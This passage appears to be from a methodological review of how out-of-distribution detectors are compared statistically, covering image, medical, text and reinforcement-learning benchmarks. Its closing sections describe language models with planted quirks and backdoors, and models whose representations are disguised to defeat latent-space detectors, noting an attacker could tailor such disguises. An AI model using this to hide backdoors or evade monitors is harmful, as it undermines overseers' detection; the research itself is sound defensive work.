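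With only a few models, a t interval over the individual leads is simpler. Suppose five models give Mahalanobis distance leads of 0.06, 0.02, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03. The mean lead is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.012 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.08. This interval applies to further models on the same 80 inputs. Including the input error of 0.047 raises the standard error to about 0.049, so for new inputs the lead is about one standard error from zero.

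*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) compares training sets for an object detector, with intervals computed by resampling four training runs. It states that these intervals leave out the uncertainty from having only 31 test photographs, and that four runs are too few for a two-sided sign test to reach the 0.05 level.

Comparing two training methods can require many trained models. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a study of two methods whose average AUROCs differed by less than 0.006 after two runs each. The study had tried to show that the methods were equivalent within a margin of 0.01, but the test gave a p-value of 0.33. With the observed standard deviation of 0.008 between runs, a study of this size had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. Four runs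 are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, so the 95% range for the required number is 4 to 3,542.

In reinforcement learning, it is especially easy to resample the wrong units because each trained agent produces so much data. An agent learns a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation, by trial and error. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including one in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Each run of a policy lasts 500 or 1,000 time steps, so 20 test runs provide at least 10,000 scores. But all of these scores reflect one policy's behaviour and detectors fitted to its data, so treating the time steps as independent would make the intervals far too narrow.

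Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment and repeated the whole procedure for each policy, including data collection, detector fitting and threshold selection. They averaged each detector's results within a policy, then resampled whole policies within each environment. Their detector, ACTI, reached an average AUROC of 0.958 (interval 0.953 to 0.963), and a version that ignores the agent's actions reached 0.949 (0.944 to 0.953). The difference was 0.010 (0.008 to 0.011). Pairing the results by policy made this last interval about a quarter as wide as it would have been without pairing.

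This bootstrap keeps the six environments fixed, so the interval applies to new policies in those environments but not to new environments. The sixty policies give good evidence that the advantage is real but small in these six environments.

An earlier pilot with a single policy suggested a gain of 0.09, nine times as large. The pilot also compared scores from different times in the same run, although many detectors' scores drift during a run even when nothing is wrong. The full study compared each score with one from the same time step of an otherwise identical run without an anomaly. Since both the number of policies and the comparison changed, the results do not show how much of the pilot's gain came from using only one policy.

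## What published comparisons establish

A reader can judge most published comparisons by asking how many inputs the test used, how large the gap was, what the error bars cover and whether OOD data influenced the settings. The answers vary across seven comparisons, including the following four. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) counted wins over 16 pairs of image datasets, and *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on texts for summarisation and translation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) looked for abnormal processing inside a model without measuring distances between representations.

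| Comparison | Test data | Gap | Uncertainty reported | OOD data used for settings | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues | 16 pairs of image datasets | Mahalanobis beats an output-based score on 12 pairs | None beside the win counts | None in the main run | No score wins everywhere |
| Müller and Hein | 5,879 OOD images, one of 44 models | FPR@95 falls by 26.9 points | Results for each model | Nothing to tune | Normalisation usually helps Mahalanobis |
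| Gutbrod and colleagues | 427 ID frames of surgery | Mahalanobis leads kNN by 21 points | None | Yes | The lead holds for one operation |
| Krumpl and colleagues | Eight OOD image sets | Top detector leads a rival by 1.4 ranks | Intervals over 56 networks | Yes | The order depends on the network |
| Hofmann and colleagues | 12 text sources | Mahalanobis between 14.6 points ahead of kNN and 11.5 behind | Deviations over five splits and runs | None for fitting | The order depends on the source |
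| Johnston and colleagues | Hard questions, two language models | One score reaches 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other | None beside the averages | Unlabelled test data for some detectors | Detection works on some tasks |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Seven attacks on four image datasets | Rating of 0.93 against 0.83 | None beside the averages | Trusted examples for fitting | A promising lead on planted backdoors |

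### Early claims for Mahalanobis and kNN distance

Lee and colleagues reported in 2018 that their Mahalanobis score beat earlier detectors on the datasets they chose, and Sun and colleagues reported the same for kNN distance in 2022.

Tajwar and colleagues tested the claim for Mahalanobis distance by comparing it, under the same conditions, with the largest class probability and ODIN, which rescales the class probabilities and slightly alters each input before scoring it. They trained the same type of network on three ID image datasets and paired these with seven OOD datasets, leaving out pairs whose classes overlapped. They did not use OOD data to tune any of the scores. They then repeated the comparison with 10% of the training data.

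| Mahalanobis distance has the higher AUROC than | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 14 of 16 pairs | 7 of 16 pairs |
| ODIN | 12 of 16 pairs | 3 of 16 pairs |

If each pair were an independent coin toss, 14 wins out of 16 would have a two-sided p-value of 0.004, 12 wins a p-value of 0.08, and 3 wins a p-value of 0.02 in the opposite direction. The evidence is weaker than these values suggest because the pairs share three ID datasets, and win counts don't show the size of each gap. Still, a score that drops from 12 wins to 3 when the training data shrink can't be called better in general.

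The researchers blame the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. That fits the arithmetic of small reference sets, but the experiment does not isolate the matrix's effect, because a network trained on a tenth of the data also has different representations. They also tested a distance without a covariance matrix, the average squared Euclidean distance to stored examples of the closest class. It beat Mahalanobis distance on 4 pairs with all the data and on 10 pairs with a tenth of it. Ten wins out of 16 is close to chance (p = 0.45), so this only weakly supports their explanation.

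Two synthetic datasets in the same paper show why neither kind of score can be best on every dataset. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all ID points and from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so the largest class probability has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training example has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray ID points, and the AUROC is 1 for the class probability and 0.325 for the distance. The ID classification accuracy is 100% in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between the scores.

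### A gain that test inputs cannot explain

Müller and Hein's comparison is narrower, since they tested only what length normalisation adds to Mahalanobis distance. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, it cut FPR@95 by 26.9 points. The published percentages limit how often the two versions can disagree on individual images, though they don't give the exact rate. Even at the highest possible rate, the standard error of the difference on 5,879 images is 1.2 points, which gives an interval of about 25 to 29 points. This interval leaves out error in the threshold, which is small if the threshold was set on thousands of ID images.

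Chance in the choice of OOD images therefore cannot explain the gain for this classifier. SwinV2-B may be an unusually favourable case, because it illustrates the problem that the method corrects. The better evidence for a general effect is that normalisation improved on plain Mahalanobis distance for nearly all 44 models, although models trained on the same images are not fully independent. However, the normalised version was rarely the best detector on small images in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's study.

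### Medical images and one operation

Gutbrod and colleagues built three benchmarks, each with its own classifier. The first classifier sorts cells in breast cancer tissue samples, and its near-OOD inputs are samples from other cancers, some of them in dogs. The second recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and its near-OOD inputs show other instruments and other kinds of surgery. The third separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its near-OOD inputs are scans with stroke damage or tumours, and scans from a different type of machine.

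The table gives AUROC on near-OOD inputs, on a scale from 0 to 100. Energy and the largest class probability use only the classifier's outputs. SCALE rescales the network's internal activations and then computes an energy score.

| Score | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
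| kNN distance | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
| SCALE | 55.7 | 39.0 | 84.3 | 59.7 |
| Largest class probability | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

The first row is not a fair comparison with the others. The multi-layer version learns its layer weights from labelled ID and OOD images, and the OOD images come from the same datasets as the test images. All detectors could tune settings on these data, but choosing one or two settings gives far less room to adapt to the test datasets than fitting weights does.

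Gutbrod and colleagues themselves call this result potentially misleading, for a different reason. Early layers respond to colours and edges, so the score may detect a different scanner or laboratory rather than a different disease. Their tissue data support this explanation. The score almost perfectly separated one group of samples that differed from the ID data in species, cancer type, scanner and laboratory, but it did much worse on another group that differed only in cancer type.

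The paper reports no error bars for the main results, but its appendix gives enough counts to estimate some. The intervals below are for the lead of last-layer Mahalanobis distance over kNN distance. They assume Gaussian scores with equal spread, a correlation of 0.6 between the AUROC estimates, and independent inputs.

| Benchmark | ID test inputs | Lead over kNN | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
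| Tissue | about 230 cells from 5 slides | 1.6 | −1.6 to 4.8 |
| Surgery | 427 frames from 1 operation | 21.0 | 18 to 24 |
| Brain | about 185 scans | −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 |

On tissue samples, it is unclear which of the two distances performs better, because the number of ID cells is small and the tens of thousands of OOD cells cannot make up for that. On brain scans, kNN distance seems to perform slightly better. The difference would no longer be significant with a design effect of about 2.2, which is possible because some people in the collection had several scans.

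The surgery interval rests on the least secure assumption, although it looks conclusive, because all 427 ID frames come from a single video. If that operation had unusual lighting or camera position, every frame would share it. One operation also gives no information about how much the AUROC varies between operations. Resampling whole videos would not help, since each resample would contain the same one. The 21-point lead is large enough to take seriously, but the data establish it only if this operation represents normal surgery.

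The classifier is another source of error. The comparison uses one trained network per benchmark, and kNN distance varied widely between training seeds in Szyc and colleagues' experiment. A second surgery classifier might therefore show a much smaller lead or a larger one.

The evidence for a difference between families of scores is stronger. On near-OOD inputs, last-layer Mahalanobis distance beat every score based only on the classifier's outputs in all three benchmarks. It led the best of those scores by 1.8 points on tissue, which is within the noise, by 10.5 on surgery, and by 36.6 on brain scans, which is far outside the noise.

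Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the failure of output-based scores to misplaced confidence. Their surgery classifier averaged 79% confidence when it labelled an ID instrument as a grasper, but 94% when it gave the same label to frames of robotic surgery in pigs, which contained none of the known instruments. The output-based scores averaged an AUROC of 33.7 on those frames, so in most pairs of an ID and an OOD frame they ranked the OOD frame as more in-distribution, as Saghir's distance score did with hate speech.

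Even the difference between families has an exception. On the far-OOD inputs for surgery, which show eye operations and the inside of the bowel, ODIN reached 71.8, compared with 51.5 for last-layer Mahalanobis distance and 37.8 for kNN distance.

Several detectors, including Mahalanobis and kNN distance, have perfect AUROCs in the far-OOD results for brain scans. The OOD inputs were at most 30 heart scans and 20 abdomen scans. With 20 scans, a perfect AUROC has a lower limit of only 0.83 without assumptions about the scores. Heart scans are probably easy to tell from brain scans, but the perfect results do not help to choose between detectors.

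### The same detectors on 56 networks

SCALE ranked tenth of the 24 detectors on the medical near-OOD images. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, which used ImageNet as the ID source, it ranked first of 21 detectors. They ranked the detectors on each of 56 networks and averaged the ranks. SCALE had an average rank of 5.15 (95% interval 4.08 to 6.22). GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, averaged 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24).

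These intervals describe variation between networks, not between test images. Detectors are ranked against each other, so a network that suits SCALE may worsen GRAM's rank. The two average ranks can therefore be negatively correlated, which AUROCs on shared inputs rarely are. In that case, a paired analysis gives a larger standard error for the difference than one that assumes independence. The gap of 1.39 ranks would be significant if the averages were independent (p = 0.03), but a correlation of −0.2 would raise the p-value to 0.05.

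The 56 networks are not a random sample of training recipes either. About fifteen of them use adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors), with different strengths or kinds of alteration. A different detection score could rank first in a collection with fewer of these networks.

The evidence that the ranking of scores depends on the network is much stronger than the evidence that SCALE ranks first. SCALE did very well on the network trained with the standard recipe, but its results varied widely on the others. GRAM and fDBD (distance to the decision boundaries) averaged only about 2 AUROC points lower on the other networks than on the standard one. Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend scores such as GRAM, kNN distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance for networks with unusual training, and the established leaders for standard ones. This advice is based on stability,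 and a stable score can still be mediocre. They tuned on a validation set with both ID and OOD images, so someone without OOD examples may see different results.

Their data also show that the ranking of the scores can change for a reason unrelated to the OOD images. They computed AUROC separately for ID images that the network classified correctly and those it misclassified.

| Score | OOD against correctly classified ID | OOD against misclassified ID |
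|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| kNN distance | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 |

AUROC over all ID images is the average of the two columns, weighted by the share of images in each. The largest class probability scores 1.6 points higher than kNN distance on correctly classified images and 16.3 points lower on the others, so its overall AUROC is higher only if the network misclassifies fewer than about 9% of ID images. The standard ImageNet network misclassifies 24%. A very accurate classifier on an easy ID source could reverse the order even with the same OOD images.

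In the study, average OOD detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard network and then declined slightly. The decline may be real, but the paper's p-values do not show that it is. The correlation is only −0.08 in the declining part and 0.04 over all networks, yet the paper gives p-values far below 0.001 for both. A correlation of 0.04 needs nearly 7,000 independent observations to reach a p-value of 0.001. The study had only 56 networks, so the test must have treated combinations of network, detector and OOD data as separate observations.

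No family of detectors leads consistently when ImageNet is the ID source, which agrees with Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results. When the best detectors score closely, even hundreds of OOD images can be too few to rank them, as with the top two on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

### Mahalanobis and kNN distance on text

Hofmann and colleagues tested both distances on a language model that summarises BBC news articles. The OOD texts were articles from other news outlets, Reddit posts, and casual dialogues. For each text, they averaged the token vectors from either the part of the model that processes the input or the part that generates the summary. The table gives the AUROCs on a scale of 0 to 100.

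| OOD texts | Input: Mahalanobis | Input: kNN | Output: Mahalanobis | Output: kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 69.0 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| Newsroom (38 publications) | 86.4 | 73.8 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Reddit | 98.6 | 94.5 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Dialogues | 99.8 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 97.3 |

Mahalanobis distance outperforms kNN distance on all four sources with input vectors, but with output vectors each does better on two. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, Mahalanobis distance leads by 14.6 points with input vectors, while kNN distance leads by 11.5 points with output vectors. The model and the articles are the same in both comparisons, so a paper that tested only one kind of vector would have reached a conclusion that depended on which kind it chose.

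A second experiment tested an English-to-French translation model on eight OOD sources. kNN distance beat Mahalanobis distance on five sources with input vectors and on six with output vectors. With input vectors, both distances averaged about 71.0, but Mahalanobis distance led by 5.7 points on legal texts and kNN distance led by 4.2 points on a set of news sentences.

Those news sentences come from the same translation competition as the training data. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 49 on them, so by that measure they may differ little from the training data. Whether such sentences should count as OOD depends on the detector's purpose.

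The paper gives standard deviations for every AUROC, mostly between 0.01 and 0.5 points for the two distances. These measure variation across five data splits and training runs, not across new samples of test texts, so they are not error bars for the comparison. For example, the AUROC of perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's output is under the model itself, had a standard deviation of 0.00 on four of the eight translation sources, probably because the same model scored the same texts every time. A new sample of texts would have changed the result.

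The main text does not state how many test texts each source contributed, so a reader cannot compute intervals from the table. The 14.6-point gap on CNN and Daily Mail articles would be significant with about 55 ID and 55 OOD texts, even if the two AUROC estimates were uncorrelated, and the test sets were very likely at least that large. The 0.7-point gap on Newsroom articles would need almost 4,000 texts of each kind to be significant, assuming a correlation of 0.6. Without the counts, a reader cannot check whether that small lead is real.

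The choice of distance also matters less here than averaging the token vectors. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. In-distribution texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while out-of-distribution texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

The paper's own method, AP-OOD, learns how much weight to give each token and includes Mahalanobis distance on averaged token vectors as a special case. On the input vectors for CNN and Daily Mail articles, its AUROC was 97.5, compared with 69.0 for Mahalanobis distance. This 28.5-point gap is larger than any plausible error from the choice of test inputs. In translation, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. With output vectors, kNN distance beat AP-OOD by 3.7 points on medical texts and by 7.7 on legal texts.

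The ranking of the output-based scores also differed between tasks. In summarisation, perplexity averaged 63.8, far below the 86.0 of Mahalanobis distance on output vectors. In translation, it averaged 72.3, slightly above the 71.5 of Mahalanobis distance. The researchers suggest that a text has many good summaries but few good translations, so an uncertain output is a clearer sign of an out-of-distribution input in translation.

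### Language models with a planted quirk

A language model may process an input abnormally even when the text looks ordinary. Mechanistic anomaly detection means looking for such cases in the model's internal computation. To test a detector, researchers need a model that processes some inputs abnormally, and they need a way to know which inputs those are.

Johnston and colleagues obtained this with "quirky" language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, capital cities, populations and other topics, with a character named in each prompt. The training answer is correct if the character is Alice, but if the character is Bob, it follows a faulty rule of thumb that is right only some of the time. Prompts with Alice are the ID inputs, and prompts with Bob are the OOD inputs.

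The original version of these data used only two names, one for each role, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the prompt did not contain "Alice". The researchers therefore used 16 names for each role. The reference set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test contained hard questions with twelve other names for each role. A score that rises for any hard question or new name can't use that to separate OOD prompts from ID prompts, because the ID test prompts also contain hard questions and new names. With the extra names, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on Mistral rose on only one task, which was arithmetic. On the other tasks it stayed the same or fell, often by a lot.

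The researchers excluded model-task combinations in which the model never learned to treat the two roles differently. This doesn't harm the comparison, because the exclusion depends on the model's answers rather than on how well a detector did.

The detectors that used only the reference set, including Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, did clearly better than chance on average but made many errors. Results were generally worse on Llama than on Mistral. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average AUROC was below 0.8 and many were close to 0.5.

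Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97 between their results. This suggests that switching from one to the other will not help on a task where the first fails. The correlation does not show that the two are equally good, since one could do worse by the same amount on every task. A paired test also uses a different correlation. In preliminary experiments, a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain version.

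Detectors with access to unlabelled test data did modestly better. The best one combines Mahalanobis distance with distance along the direction in which the test data vary most compared with the reference set. It averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The two averages cover partly different tasks because of the exclusions, so not all of this gap comes from the models.

Johnston and colleagues also separated questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer from those on which they differ.

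| Detector with unlabelled test data | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Combined distance, Llama | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Combined distance, Mistral | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Likelihood ratio, Mistral | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians, Mistral | 0.801 | 0.744 |

In three of the four cases, detection was better when the answers agreed, so the detectors were not simply recognising wrong answers. They may have recognised the faulty rule, which was the aim, or just the type of character in the prompt. These AUROCs are consistent with both explanations, because the character always determines the rule in these data.

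### Functional attribution against latent distances

Scores based on a model's internal representations can miss inputs that an attacker has crafted to cause harmful behaviour while the representations look normal. More test data does not remove this weakness. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore measure how an input's loss (the model's error on it) responds to small changes in the model.

1. Change the trained weights slightly and at random, many times.
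2. Each time, record the model's loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, using the model's original prediction as the correct answer for the new input.
3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted example, and average the correlations.

If the model handles the new input the same way as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low average correlation marks an anomaly.

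The main tests use backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. On language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor, including in models with deliberately disguised representations, where they found that latent-space methods fail. On image models, they used the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which assesses defences against backdoors and is not comparable with an AUROC. Averaged over seven attacks and four datasets, their method scored 0.93 and the next best 0.83.

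The headline averages have no error bars, so the size of the lead is uncertain. If the seven attacks and four datasets make 28 independent combinations, a lead of 0.095 (the more exact figure for one common setting) would be significant as long as the standard deviation of the leads across combinations was below about 0.25, which is a generous limit for a rating of this kind. But attacks on the same dataset share images, so there are fewer than 28 independent results.

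The choice of settings needs the same scrutiny. For image classifiers, the researchers average the correlations within each class and use the highest average, because this detected backdoors better than a plain average. If they made that choice using the attacks in the final test, it would account for some of the method's lead.

For the disguised models, a few points of AUROC would not change how functional attribution compares with latent distances. These models were designed to defeat latent-space detectors, so the failure of those detectors is informative even without a precise estimate. An interval computed over test inputs would describe only this particular disguise, and an attacker who knows about functional attribution could try to build a disguise that defeats it too.

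The AUROCs of 0.98 on backdoors and 0.79 and 0.94 on quirky models don't show which method is better, because the models, anomalies and test inputs all differ. A fixed trigger phrase may be easier to detect than a faulty rule of thumb. A direct comparison would require computing both kinds of score on the same prompts and testing the paired difference.
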